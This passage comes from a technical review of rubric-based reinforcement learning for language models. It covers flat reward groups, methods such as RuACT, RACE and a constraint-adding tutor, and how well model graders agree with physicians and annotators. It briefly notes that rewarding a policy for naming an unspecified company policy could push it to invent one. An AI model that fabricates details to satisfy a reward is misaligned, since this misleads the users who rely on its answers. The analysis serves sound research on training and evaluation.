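*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* counts whole groups of answers instead of individual criteria. Its method, RACE, trains one model, Qwen3-8B, alternately to answer prompts and to write their rubrics. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, uses the rubric to give each answer one overall score. Of 32,653 groups, 24.5% had no spread in their scores. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of those groups and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%.

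Only a quarter of groups can be flat even though three fifths of criteria are inactive, because a group is flat only if the total scores tie. The untrained model's answers to the OTC question, for example, would not have tied even with six of ten criteria inactive. This also explains much of why low-scoring flat groups are so rare. A few criteria that no answer can meet lower every answer's score, but the other criteria can still separate the answers.

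The rubrics also differ. In the Qwen3-4B run, stronger models wrote fixed rubrics with access to reference answers, so the rubrics could require facts that the policy did not know. In RACE, the policy writes its own rubrics without reference answers, which probably makes impossible requirements less common. RACE also updates the rubric writer when too many groups score uniformly high. Its flat share stayed fairly steady, at 24.2% early in training and 22.4% at the end. In a comparison run that switched between the two tasks on a fixed schedule, the flat share among 100 test prompts was 27–32% up to step 800 and 44% at step 1,000.

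The paper concludes that some groups have no spread in scores because every answer satisfies the whole rubric. That may be right, but a lenient grader would produce the same pattern. In about 75% of all groups, including those with some spread, every answer scored at least 0.8, and a grader with 1.7 billion parameters may be poor at finding faults in answers from a model almost five times its size. Each answer has only one overall score, so there are no verdicts on individual criteria to show which explanation is correct.

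### Missing behaviour and missing distinctions

With eight rollouts, a criterion can look unreachable by chance. If the policy meets it 5% of the time, all eight rollouts will fail it in 66% of groups. *RuACT* checked this by sampling more answers from the untrained Qwen3-4B. Of the criteria that had looked unreachable, 17% were met at least once in 32 further answers, and only 21% in 64. For most of these criteria, a larger rollout group would use more compute without producing a success.

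On 100 unreachable cases, the model met the criterion in 1.13% of fresh answers to the ordinary prompt, 3.38% with generic instructions added, and 91.25% when the prompt included the criterion. According to the paper, this is evidence that the model can produce the behaviour but rarely does so without being asked.

That inference holds better for some criteria than for others. A model that can explain why males are more susceptible, but usually doesn't, needs only a reminder. The criterion "States that inheritance is X-linked recessive" gives away the answer, so a model can repeat it without working it out. The 91.25% counts both cases, so it overstates how much the model already knew.

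Stating saturated criteria in the prompt only raised satisfaction from 98.25% to 100%, so a different test was needed. A separate grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it met the criterion, without seeing the earlier verdicts. Its scores varied for 71% of the saturated criteria, compared with 29% of the unreachable ones. The 71% includes any variation, however small, and some of it could come from inconsistent grading. Still, the result suggests that yes-or-no verdicts often hide real differences in how well answers meet a criterion.

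### Guiding the policy to an unreachable criterion

The first of the paper's two remedies uses unreachable criteria as private hints. For each prompt, it adds up to three of the criteria with the largest weights to the input of a frozen copy of the policy, which then writes one guided answer. If that answer earns a higher total reward than each of the eight ordinary rollouts, the hints count as helpful and the method goes ahead. Otherwise the group gets a normal GRPO update.

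The policy does not imitate the guided answer. Instead the method takes the best ordinary rollout, $y^*$, and compares two sets of next-token probabilities at each position $t$: those of the copy, which sees the prompt with hints, $x^+$, and those of the policy, which sees only $x$. An extra loss pulls the second set towards the first:

$$\ell(x)=\frac{a_x}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x^+,y^*_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^*_{<t})\big)$$

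Here $M$ is the set of token positions, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $a_x$ is 1 if the guided answer won and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore learns to write as though it had seen the hints.

The guided answer won in 44.86% of 10,780 attempts. Meeting the hinted criteria often made the answer worse on other criteria. When the researchers skipped the comparison and always used the hints, the HealthBench score fell from 38.57% to 37.45%. The score on test questions from Gunjal and colleagues' medical set was nearly unchanged, going from 55.15% to 55.18%.

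To test whether the policy could meet criteria without hints, they tracked 931 criteria that had been unreachable at the start. After 200 steps of ordinary GRPO, 35.02% of these were met by at least one of eight unguided answers. Adding the hints raised this to 38.78%, and the full method reached 42.86%. The result for ordinary GRPO matters most for choosing prompts, because about a third of the criteria that seemed out of reach became reachable without hints. Repeated sampling explains some of that, but probably less than half, since 32 extra answers from the untrained model included a success for only 17% of the criteria.

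### Splitting a saturated criterion

The second remedy replaces part of a saturated criterion's weight with finer child criteria. A language model proposes them from the question and the parent criterion, without seeing the rollouts. The grader then judges the current rollouts on each proposal, and the method keeps up to three that some rollouts meet and others fail. If $m$ children of criterion $j$ survive, rollout $i$ earns from that criterion

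$$\frac{w_j}{W}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,c_{ij}+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}c_{ijk}\Big]$$

where $c_{ijk}$ is the verdict on child $k$ and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The family as a whole can never count for more than the original criterion did.

In the paper's example, the question is which muscles take part in breathing out. All eight rollouts met the criterion of explaining that the abdominal muscles contract to raise pressure. This criterion has three child criteria, which cover the external oblique, the internal oblique and the transversus abdominis. Two rollouts met the first, four met the second and four met the third. A rollout that met all three received the parent criterion's full weight, one that met two received 83% of it, and one that met none received half.

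At least part of the new spread in this group looks like grading error. Two of the rollouts gave the same account of the transversus abdominis, that it "contracts to increase abdominal pressure", but the grader passed one and failed the other on that child criterion. Two others used almost identical words to describe the obliques as compressing the abdominal cavity, and again one passed and one failed. The filter cannot remove these errors because it selects for disagreement.

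A larger test suggests that the children do carry some real information. An independent grader compared answers in 300 rollout groups, and the researchers measured how often the rewards agreed with it, giving half credit for tied rewards, so chance is 50%. Agreement rose from 57.74% with the original criteria to 60.77% with the children, while the share of answer pairs with different rewards rose from 65.92% to 88.85%. Shuffled children, used as a control, separated even more pairs (90.44%) but lowered agreement to 53.62%.

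By a rough calculation from these averages, the reward is right on about 62% of the pairs it separates, both before and after the finer criteria are added. The finer criteria seem to have let the reward separate more pairs without improving its mediocre accuracy. They were also hard to find. Of 93,523 proposed child criteria, 64.10% got the same verdict on all eight rollouts, and the method kept only 21.06%.

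With both remedies, Qwen3-4B averaged 59.12% on four medical and scientific benchmarks, compared with 56.52% for GRPO and 52.79% for the untrained model. The hints alone gave 57.59% and the children alone 57.34%. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 45.04% under GRPO to 47.17%. The gains were nearly the same size under a second model grader. These comparisons use the same number of training steps but not the same amount of compute, since the hints and children require extra generation and grading.

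### Shifting weight to the criteria that separate answers

A less resource-intensive approach leaves the rubric alone and changes how much each criterion counts. Tyagi and colleagues observe that the criteria that currently distinguish a policy's answers are often not the ones people weighted most heavily. Their method, POW3R, gives more weight in the training reward to criteria on which the current rollouts differ, while the final evaluation keeps the human weights. Across three starting models and two datasets, POW3R beat ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

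*RuACT* tested a simplified version that multiplies each weight by

$$1+2\,\bar c_j(1-\bar c_j)$$

where $\bar c_j$ is the share of rollouts that meet the criterion. The multiplier is 1.5 when half of them do, about 1.2 when one in eight does, and 1 when the verdict is unanimous.

Independent tests found smaller benefits than one might expect from the 24 wins. The simplified version raised the four-benchmark average by 0.8 points with Qwen3-4B and 0.2 with Qwen3-1.7B. In the experiments in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, POW3R itself scored about 0.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO. This kind of reweighting could not have helped the untrained model with the inheritance pattern in the OTC case, because all eight rollouts failed that criterion.

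### Repairing a prompt or skipping it

A simpler alternative to repairing flat groups is to drop them. *RuACT* compared its method with a version of GRPO that uses DAPO's sampling, which replaces flat groups with groups from other prompts. On the two medical benchmarks, GRPO averaged 45.59%, the DAPO version 47.78% and the full method 48.23%. Replacing flat groups therefore accounted for more than four fifths of the full method's gain over GRPO. Each result comes from one training run, so the remaining 0.45 points are weak evidence that repair is better. Repair and DAPO's sampling could also be combined, since DAPO's rule does nothing about inactive criteria in groups whose scores still vary.

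By contrast, RACE sorts flat or nearly flat groups by how much the answers differ in wording and meaning. If the answers are nearly identical, it skips the group. If they differ, it treats the rubric as the problem, stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and later trains the model to write rubrics that separate such pairs. The full method averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 70.9 for a version that still alternated between training the policy and the rubric writer but replaced this sorting with a plain filter for flat groups. One weakness is that the old rubric's scores determine which stored answer counts as better, so the model learns to write rubrics that widen the existing preference even if it was wrong.

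The results favour finding out why a prompt looks useless before removing it. If the answers are nearly the same and all good, keeping the prompt gains little. If they differ in ways a user would care about, the rubric is probably too coarse. If they all miss something important, a developer can state the missing criterion in the prompt and see whether the policy then meets it. If it does, guidance during training may help. If it doesn't, the prompt may be worth trying again later, since ordinary training makes the policy able to meet some of these criteria. Developers can also change the prompt itself.

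### Limits of the logs

Random grading errors probably make the share of inactive criteria look too low. If Qwen3-32B erred on 3% of verdicts, about a fifth of the criteria that should have received a unanimous verdict would appear to separate the rollouts. The true share of inactive criteria would then be closer to three quarters than three fifths. Consistent errors make the share look too high. A criterion looks unreachable if the grader rejects every correct paraphrase, and saturated if the grader passes any mention of the topic.

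Once a criterion is saturated, new rollouts also stop providing the failures needed to check whether the grader still works. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied a related problem in school mathematics, where a successful answer had to be both correct and in a set format. Training raised the share of answers in the right format from 42% to 98%. They scored the format checker by how often it ranked a successful answer above a failed one, and its score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, close to chance. The checker still recognised badly formatted answers almost perfectly, but its score fell because nearly all the failures now had the right format and the wrong answer.

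For a perfect format checker, the measure equals $1-q/2$, where $q$ is the share of failed answers that have the right format, so it falls towards 0.5 as $q$ approaches 1. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing a checker on the kind of failures it is meant to catch, and keeping such failures in any data used to retrain it. Training only on prompts at the edge of the policy's ability would leave few of these failures for skills the policy has already mastered.

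These policies are all small, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably saturate more of the same criteria and meet more of those that Qwen3-4B could not, but none of the logs measure how many more. The detailed counts also come mostly from medicine, where a rubric can name a dose or a diagnosis. RACE's prompts also cover dialogue, code and instruction following, but its figures combine them, so there is no separate rate for open-ended writing.

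## On which kinds of prompt graders agree about quality

Training logs don't show whether a grader's verdicts were right, so researchers ask people to judge the same answers and measure how often the grader agrees with them. People also disagree with one another, more on some kinds of prompt than on others, so it is hard to interpret a grader's agreement rate without knowing how often people agree with each other.

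### Expert questions

The largest body of such data comes from HealthBench, where 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, treating each pairing of one answer with one criterion as a case. Most of the 29,511 cases had verdicts from exactly two physicians, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

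The physicians agreed in more than three quarters of cases and passed 77% of the answers. Two people who each passed 77% at random would agree about 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. A rough calculation from these averages puts the physicians' kappa at about 0.36.

HealthBench's own grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. An F1 score combines how often a grader's "met" verdicts are correct with how often it marks an answer "met" when the answer does meet the criterion. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for "not met", so a grader cannot do well by passing everything. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation, so GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

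Newer graders have higher scores on similar material. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medical practice. Two physicians independently judged one model's answers, and a review group that included physicians settled their disagreements, giving 997 final verdicts. Against these verdicts, nine grader configurations scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on balanced F1, a measure similar to macro F1. The best was the open model Qwen3.8-27B with its extended reasoning switched off. The two physicians scored only 0.756 against each other on the same measure.

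The graders' scores don't show that they are better than physicians, because Hisada and colleagues compared the graders with the settled verdicts but the physicians with one another. An error by either physician therefore counted as a disagreement. If two physicians err independently and equally often, agreement on 75.6% of verdicts means that each is right about 86% of the time. By that estimate, the best graders are roughly as reliable as a single physician. The rise from 0.709 to 0.851 also overstates progress, because GPT-4.1's score came from a comparison with individual physicians' verdicts, which include their errors.

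*ClinConsensus* (2026) tested a grader on Chinese clinical rubrics against two groups of physicians, each of which gave 82,500 verdicts on the same criteria. The grader's macro F1 was between 0.81 and 0.84. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used Gemini-3-Flash to mark students' answers to college chemistry questions. Gemini agreed with the human markers on 78.0% of 819 verdicts, or 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. A smaller model that earlier researchers had trained for the task reached 86.8%, so some of Gemini's disagreement with the human markers was avoidable.

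### Explicit constraints

An instruction such as "use no more than 200 words and do not mention the price" seems easier to grade than medical advice. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 842 instructions and 6,011 answers. For each instruction, they sampled several answers from one model, as GRPO does to form a rollout group. Annotators judged whether each answer met each constraint. One answer counted as better than another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more.

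The main measure was Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when a grader puts the answers in the same order as the reference and about 0 when its order is random. A new group of people scored 0.755. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 0.609, the open model GLM-4.6 scored 0.422, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.285. Qwen3-32B was also the grader in the medical training run that *RuACT* logged. Ranking answers to constrained instructions is a different task from checking medical criteria, but the low score is a reason to be cautious about its verdicts in that run.

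The graders' main weakness was failing to notice violations. Gemini-3-Pro had an F1 of 0.909 on constraints that the answer met and 0.681 on those it broke, while Qwen3-32B had 0.853 and 0.336. Qwen3-32B's 0.853 is almost no evidence of skill, because the answers met 74.6% of the constraints and a grader that passed everything would get an F1 of roughly 0.85 on met constraints.

Graders did better on constraints about numbers and format than on those about style or the social situation, where they were also furthest behind people. They were less accurate when there were more constraints and when stronger models wrote the answers. Wen and colleagues suggest that these answers are harder to rank because they are better and vary less. If so, a grader that works early in training may become less useful as the policy improves.

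Giving the grader a checklist helped considerably. GLM-4.6 scored 0.422 when it checked each constraint on a list and 0.270 when it compared whole answers without a list. Qwen3-32B scored 0.285 with a checklist and 0.129 without one.

*SEQUOR* (2026) paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and found that all four graders were better at detecting violations than compliance, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found. This is probably because the test used answers meant either to satisfy or to break a constraint, and deliberate violations are usually more obvious than accidental ones. Ordinary rollouts are closer to the answers in *IF-RewardBench*.

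Experts can agree closely on whether an answer meets its constraints, even when a model grader agrees with them less. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) used programs to check formatting and wording, and GPT-4o-mini to check constraints on meaning or on business and legal requirements. On 250 answers, two experts had an agreement score of 0.94 with each other, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.82 with one and 0.83 with the other. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), which also tests graders one constraint at a time, found that model graders' reliability varied with the type and number of constraints.

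### Stories and other creative writing

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses Reddit votes as its human reference. Users post stories in response to a shared prompt, and readers vote for the ones they like. The collection has 43,827 pairs of stories for training graders and 2,480 for testing them. To make the votes more reliable, Fein and colleagues kept only stories with at least ten upvotes and pairs whose vote counts differed by at least 25%. They also required the more popular story to be the later one, so that it had not had more time to collect votes. They then balanced the pairs by length, because the preferred story had been longer in 65% of them.

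The best untrained grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so 70% of the time, and two small open models 58% and 60%. Reward models trained on the LitBench pairs, including one built on a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, reached 78%. Training a model to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered the figure to 72%.

The trained model's advantage carried over poorly to new stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 of the prompts, then asked 46 people to compare the stories that the trained model ranked highest and lowest for each prompt. People chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. This is a weak result for a comparison between the two extremes of the ranking, though Fein and colleagues treat it as confirmation that the model generalises. On four of five other writing benchmarks, the model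 scored between 47% and 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

Reddit stories can differ in competence as well as appeal. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate taste. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of model-written texts in eight genres. They first removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers included a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

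Fourteen untrained graders chose the preferred text 53.9% of the time on average. Four conventional reward models, which output a score without written reasoning, averaged 52.7%. That second average is doubtful because two of the models have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error.

Untrained graders' accuracy varied widely around the average. Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 68.7% in English and Gemini-2.5-Pro 65.7%, both well above chance on 1,200 pairs, while o3 scored 48.1%. The 81.8% that Ying and colleagues report for "generative" reward models, which reason in writing before they choose, is one model's score in English. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two generative models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English. Written reasoning lowered accuracy in LitBench, so it is unclear from these two studies whether it helps with creative work.

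Two graders have scores on both benchmarks, which allows a more direct comparison. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0% on LitBench and 49.3% on the English part of WritingPreferenceBench, and o4-mini scored 70.0% and 56.6%. The removal of obvious faults from WritingPreferenceBench may explain part of the drop. But the writers, readers and grader instructions also differed, and Fein and colleagues say that grammatical errors were not typical of the losing stories in LitBench.

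The results by genre are rough because some genres have very few pairs. The Chinese poetry scores are nearly all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests about eleven pairs. On English scripts, though, 13 of the 14 graders scored below 50%, and the group's average was 32%, so the graders tended to share a preference opposite to the annotators'. A shared error like this would not average out in training.

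Both creative tests used graders from 2025 or earlier. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the test results are poor estimates of what the best current graders can do.

A preference shared by two of three annotators is also weak evidence that a grader is wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of models' answers to open-ended questions, 25 for each example. Reward models and language-model graders matched human ratings less well on answers that divided the raters, even when overall quality was comparable. On such answers, an average rating can hide two groups with opposite preferences. A grader that confidently favours one answer then matches only one group's preference, and GRPO trains the model towards that preference for all users.

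### Why the figures do not form a ranking

| Task | Human reference | Items | Agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-language medical criteria, Borgohain and Mariathas | Individual physicians | 60,896 verdicts | Macro F1: GPT-4.1 0.709; physicians 0.57–0.73 |
| Japanese medical criteria, Hisada and colleagues | Physicians' verdicts after review | 997 verdicts | Balanced F1: best grader 0.851; physicians with each other 0.756 |
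| Ranking answers by constraints met, Wen and colleagues | Annotators' verdicts after checks | 6,011 answers | Rank correlation: best grader 0.609; people 0.755 |
| Checking constraints on meaning, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* | Two experts | 250 answers | Agreement score: grader 0.82–0.83; experts 0.94 |
| Choosing between Reddit stories, Fein and colleagues | Readers' votes | 2,480 pairs | Accuracy: best untrained grader 73%; trained models 78% |
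| Choosing between texts free of obvious faults, Ying and colleagues | At least two of three annotators | 1,800 pairs | Accuracy: untrained average 53.9%; best untrained grader in English 68.7% |

By an approximate conversion, the best grader of constraints orders more pairs correctly than the 73% for stories, although the last column of the table seems to put graders of constraints lower. Without ties, a rank correlation of $\tau$ means that the grader orders a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs correctly, so Gemini-3-Pro's 0.609 corresponds to about 80% of pairs and the human 0.755 to about 88%. The conversion is approximate because real rankings contain ties.

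A grader's reported accuracy depends on the choice of test items as much as on the measure. The two creative tests left out pairs on which people had no clear preference, and *IF-RewardBench* dropped comparisons that its annotators found ambiguous. A rollout group has no such filter. Its answers come from one policy, and many may be nearly equal in quality, so graders are probably less accurate in training than these tests suggest.

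Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. Wen and colleagues found that constraints on number and format were easier to grade than style. In *Autorubric*, two graders marked reports by research tools against the same rubrics and disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of criteria about listing items or about depth. These results support the general pattern that graders agree more about specific content than about quality of thought or expression.

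### Three causes of disagreement

A low agreement rate can have several causes, which need different remedies. The grader may lack the knowledge to judge the answer. The criterion may be vague, so two competent graders interpret it differently. Or people may want different things from the answer.

A rubric can supply knowledge the grader lacks if the rubric's writer has it, as with the bicarbonate dose. But the grader will also apply a criterion that is wrong. One HealthBench case came from Brazil, and a criterion in its machine-translated version required Brazilian emergency numbers. Eighteen models wrote 54 answers in Japanese to the case's question about chest pain, and all 54 failed that criterion. Forty-eight of them passed when Hisada and colleagues replaced the numbers with Japan's 119. Even if a physician had agreed with the grader about which answers met the original criterion, that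 agreement would not have shown that the criterion was wrong.

Rewording vague criteria to be more specific should help graders agree. For example, they can check "suggests seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days" more consistently than "gives appropriate safety advice". The HealthBench data support this only modestly, since differences between criteria explained just 3.6–6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. But the data cover only 34 criteria, about 70% of which call for a value judgement, so they don't show that wording is unimportant. A set with many more factual criteria might give a different result.

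The prompt had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked important information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no such uncertainty. The figure was 13.4% where the medical question was uncertain but the conversation was not. Physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty, but they find it harder to judge advice about a rash without knowing how long the patient has had it. Adding the missing information to the prompt may reduce disagreement more than rewriting the rubric would. However, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

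Some of the remaining disagreement may be simple inconsistency, but no physician judged the same case twice, so its share can't be measured. When the grader is a model, repeated grading can reduce this kind of error. In *IF-RewardBench*, taking the majority verdict from five attempts raised GLM-4.6's rank correlation from 0.422 to 0.484 but barely helped Qwen3-32B.

A better rubric cannot remove a difference in what people want. Fein and colleagues read a sample of LitBench pairs and found that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. A criterion that rewards a twist would probably make graders more consistent, but only by favouring one preference, and a reader who prefers quiet realism would still dislike the result. It is more honest to ask for a twist in the prompt, because readers with either preference then have a reason to accept the criterion.

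Expert rubrics can contain similar conflicts. In one original HealthBench rubric, Hisada and colleagues found a criterion that awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and another that deducted 10 points for it. They attribute such contradictions to the fact that several physicians contributed criteria and nobody reconciled them. If the physicians disagreed about the treatment, clearer wording would make the conflict easier to see without resolving it.

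### When judging is easier than producing

Rubric-based training assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Where this holds, a grader no more capable than the policy can still help the policy improve, because the grader only has to tell which of the policy's answers is better.

A schedule with ten constraints is easier to check than to produce, but each constraint gives the grader another chance to make a mistake. For example, a conference might have ten talks to fit into ten slots and ten rules to follow, such as "Dr Lee speaks before noon". There are 3,628,800 possible orders, and finding one that satisfies every rule may take a long search. Judging a proposed order takes only ten short checks, which a program could do perfectly if someone wrote the rules in code. A language model that gets each check right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right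 for about 74% of schedules.

How much easier it is to grade a diagnosis than to make one depends on what the rubric contains. In the earlier case of OTC deficiency, the policy has to work out the disease from the symptoms, but a grader whose rubric names the disease only has to check whether the answer names it too. Without that line in the rubric, the grader needs much of the knowledge required to make the diagnosis. The rubric's author has already done that work, so grading correctly is easy only if the author was right.

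A grader can check whether a sonnet has fourteen lines and follows a given rhyme scheme. Deciding which of two competent sonnets is better is harder, because a language model may not share readers' taste. Still, untrained graders did better on poetry than on any other English genre in WritingPreferenceBench, averaging about 65%. But the scores suggest that there were only 25 pairs of English poems, and individual graders ranged from 50% to 80%.

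Poems are easier for people to judge than to write, in the sense that reading two takes much less effort than writing one. But people may still prefer different poems, and a grader may not be able to predict their choices. A developer can make the task easier to grade by asking for a sonnet that never names its subject, but the policy could meet that requirement every time and still write dull sonnets.

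## Training experiments that selected or changed the prompts

When the policy's answers to a prompt no longer differ in score, a developer can change the prompt, drop it or leave it in. Several groups have trained models on selected or altered prompts and compared the results. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to ordinary rubric-based training. It used GRPO, a separate rubric for each prompt and a language model as grader. The other groups mostly used verifiable rewards or trained on fixed pairs of answers, so their results apply less directly to rubric-based training.

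### Adding a constraint when the answers become too alike

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B. The larger Qwen3-8B wrote the rubrics and scored the answers from 0 to 100 on each criterion. Training ran for three epochs, with eight rollouts per prompt, on about 4,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

Qwen3-8B also acted as the "tutor". At the start of each epoch, it read every prompt with two new answers from the current policy. It checked each answer for errors, omissions and shallow treatment, and compared the two. It changed the prompt only if both answers were strong and nearly interchangeable in content and structure. It was instructed to leave the prompt alone when in doubt.

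If the answers are indistinguishable, the tutor appends one requirement that neither of them attempted, and writes one or two criteria to check it:

$$\tilde{x}=x\oplus c,\qquad \tilde{R}(x)=R(x)\cup R_c$$

Here $c$ is the new constraint, $R_c$ is the set of criteria for it, and $\oplus$ means appending text to the prompt. The method then rescales all the weights to sum to one. Because the original request and criteria remain, any answer that satisfies the longer prompt also satisfies the shorter one. If the policy masters the longer prompt by the next epoch, the tutor can add another constraint.

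One prompt in the paper asks for a friendly workplace email that welcomes an employee back, wishes their daughter well, explains that company policy requires a doctor's note for absences of more than two days, and closes with pleasantries. Every rollout scored 100, so the standard deviation was 0 and the model could learn nothing from the group. The tutor added a requirement to name the policy. On the original criteria alone, rollouts for the longer prompt averaged 92.5, with a standard deviation of 14.9.

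These figures fit a group with six scores of 100, one of 80 and one of 60. If the reward came only from the original criteria, the advantages would be +0.50 for each score of 100, −0.84 for the 80 and −2.18 for the 60. One rollout that scored 100 cited an unfilled placeholder, "[Company Policy Name]". The rollout that scored 60 told the employee to consult a supervisor and named no policy.

The drop in scores on the original criteria is slightly odd, since a name was not part of the original request. Kim and colleagues explain that the original requirements are harder for the policy to satisfy when it must also meet a new one. Across the training set, they found that prompts with added constraints also had lower and more varied scores on their original criteria. If the grader was given the longer instruction, it may also have penalised the missing name under an old criterion.

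The example also shows that a constraint can create a spread in scores without being a good request. The prompt never gives the policy's name, so the model can only leave a blank or make one up, and rewarding it for naming a policy could encourage the latter. Such cases may be uncommon. Two other language models judged a sample of the constraints and found at least 98% compatible with the rest of the prompt and at least 96% consistent with its intent. They also judged that a reader could check 91–94% of Qwen3-8B's constraints from the instruction and answer alone.

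### How much the added constraints helped

The tests were FollowBench, AdvancedIF and InfoBench, whose instructions each contain several requirements. GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro regraded most of the policies as a check. The table gives the average of five metrics on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.12 | 52.05 |
| Fixed prompts and rubrics | 50.51 | 53.54 |
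| Prompts made harder regardless of the policy | 50.24 | 52.91 |
| Fixed prompts, rubrics adapted to the policy | 51.04 | 54.24 |
| Whole prompts rewritten to suit the policy | 51.04 | 54.16 |
| Constraints added by the tutor | 51.96 | 55.07 |

Training on fixed prompts raised the average by 1.4 points, and training with the tutor raised it by 2.8. The difference is small in absolute terms. On FollowBench, for example, the share of answers that met every constraint was 38.6% with fixed prompts and 40.9% with the tutor.

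The reported error bars cover only repeated evaluation. Kim and colleagues tested each trained policy five times, and the tutor's lead of 1.45 points over fixed prompts is about four times the standard error from those repeats. But they trained each policy only once, and another random seed might have moved the averages by a similar amount. It is somewhat reassuring that the tutor also beat fixed prompts, by 1.25 points, in a separate experiment that started from the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, before any instruction tuning.

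In one comparison, Qwen3-8B, a larger model than the policy, made every prompt harder by rewriting it four times before training. It used Evol-Instruct, an older method that doesn't account for what the policy can do, and the resulting policy did no better than the one trained on the original prompts. Fine-tuning the policy on Qwen3-8B's own answers lowered the average to 46.05.

The comparison with adapted rubrics matters more for deciding whether to repair a rubric or a prompt. Kim and colleagues argue that a rubric affects only how the grader scores the answers, whereas a prompt affects which answers the policy writes. If the answers are equally good, no new criterion can separate them fairly. The logic is sound, but the tutor's 0.9-point lead over adapted rubrics is weak evidence that this situation is common. Each method also relied on Qwen3-8B to detect the problem, and a better grader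 might have found differences that it missed.

#### Choosing which prompts to change

Kim and colleagues also kept adding constraints but changed how they chose the prompts. These averages are lower than the earlier ones because they use three of the five metrics.

| Prompts that received a constraint | Average |
|---|---|
| Those with two indistinguishable rollouts | 43.19 |
| A random 28% | 42.82 |
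| Those where Qwen3-8B's own answers were indistinguishable | 42.81 |
| Those with the most similar rollouts, by a numerical measure of meaning | 42.61 |
| Those with the lowest variance in reward | 42.54 |
| All prompts | 42.13 |

Fixed prompts averaged 42.02 on the same three metrics, so adding constraints to a random 28% of prompts achieved about two thirds of the tutor's gain. It also did slightly better than adapting the rubrics, which averaged 42.58. Most of the benefit seems to come from having some constraints in the training set, regardless of which prompts they are attached to.

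Even the remaining 0.37 points may not come from better prompt selection. The tutor read the policy's rollouts before writing each constraint, so the constraint could require something they lacked. In the random, similarity, variance and all-prompts versions, Qwen3-8B wrote the constraint from the prompt alone. The tutor version therefore differs from the others in both the choice of prompts and the information used to write the constraints.

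The tests probably also favour the method, because all three measure how well a model follows explicit constraints, and the added text gives the policy practice at this. But practice can't fully explain the results, because adding constraints to every prompt worked barely better than using the fixed prompts. The policy may have been too small to handle so many constraints, or it may have needed to train on some prompts without added constraints.

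How the tutor changes a prompt also had some effect. Adding constraints while keeping the old ones gave 43.19, compared with 42.88 for rewriting the whole prompt and 42.39 for replacing the previous constraint at each epoch. Rewriting and replacing can both produce a prompt no harder than the one before.

#### Which prompts the tutor found too easy

In its first pass, the tutor added a constraint to 25.8% of the prompts. Rewards on these prompts averaged 90.8, with a typical standard deviation of 6.2 among eight rollouts, compared with 78.2 and 10.0 on the prompts it left unchanged. So the tutor picked prompts on which the policy was already doing well, though rewards on most of them still varied between rollouts.

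Only 91 of the 3,891 prompts tested with the untrained policy (2.3%) produced flat groups, in which all eight rollouts received the same reward. Every rollout scored 100 on 84 of those prompts, and no prompt had every rollout score zero. About a quarter of groups were flat in the RACE training run, but its grader gave each answer one overall score, which is much more likely to produce an exact tie than a weighted average of several scores from 0 to 100.

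The usual filter for flat groups would therefore have removed very little here. Another 22% of prompts had a standard deviation above zero but below 3 points. On a 100-point scale, differences that small could easily come from inconsistent grading, and GRPO would still turn them into full-sized advantages. That is a good reason to look for near-ties as well as exact ties. But the version that selected prompts by this threshold did worse than random selection, so the experiment doesn't establish that low variance is a good rule for choosing prompts.

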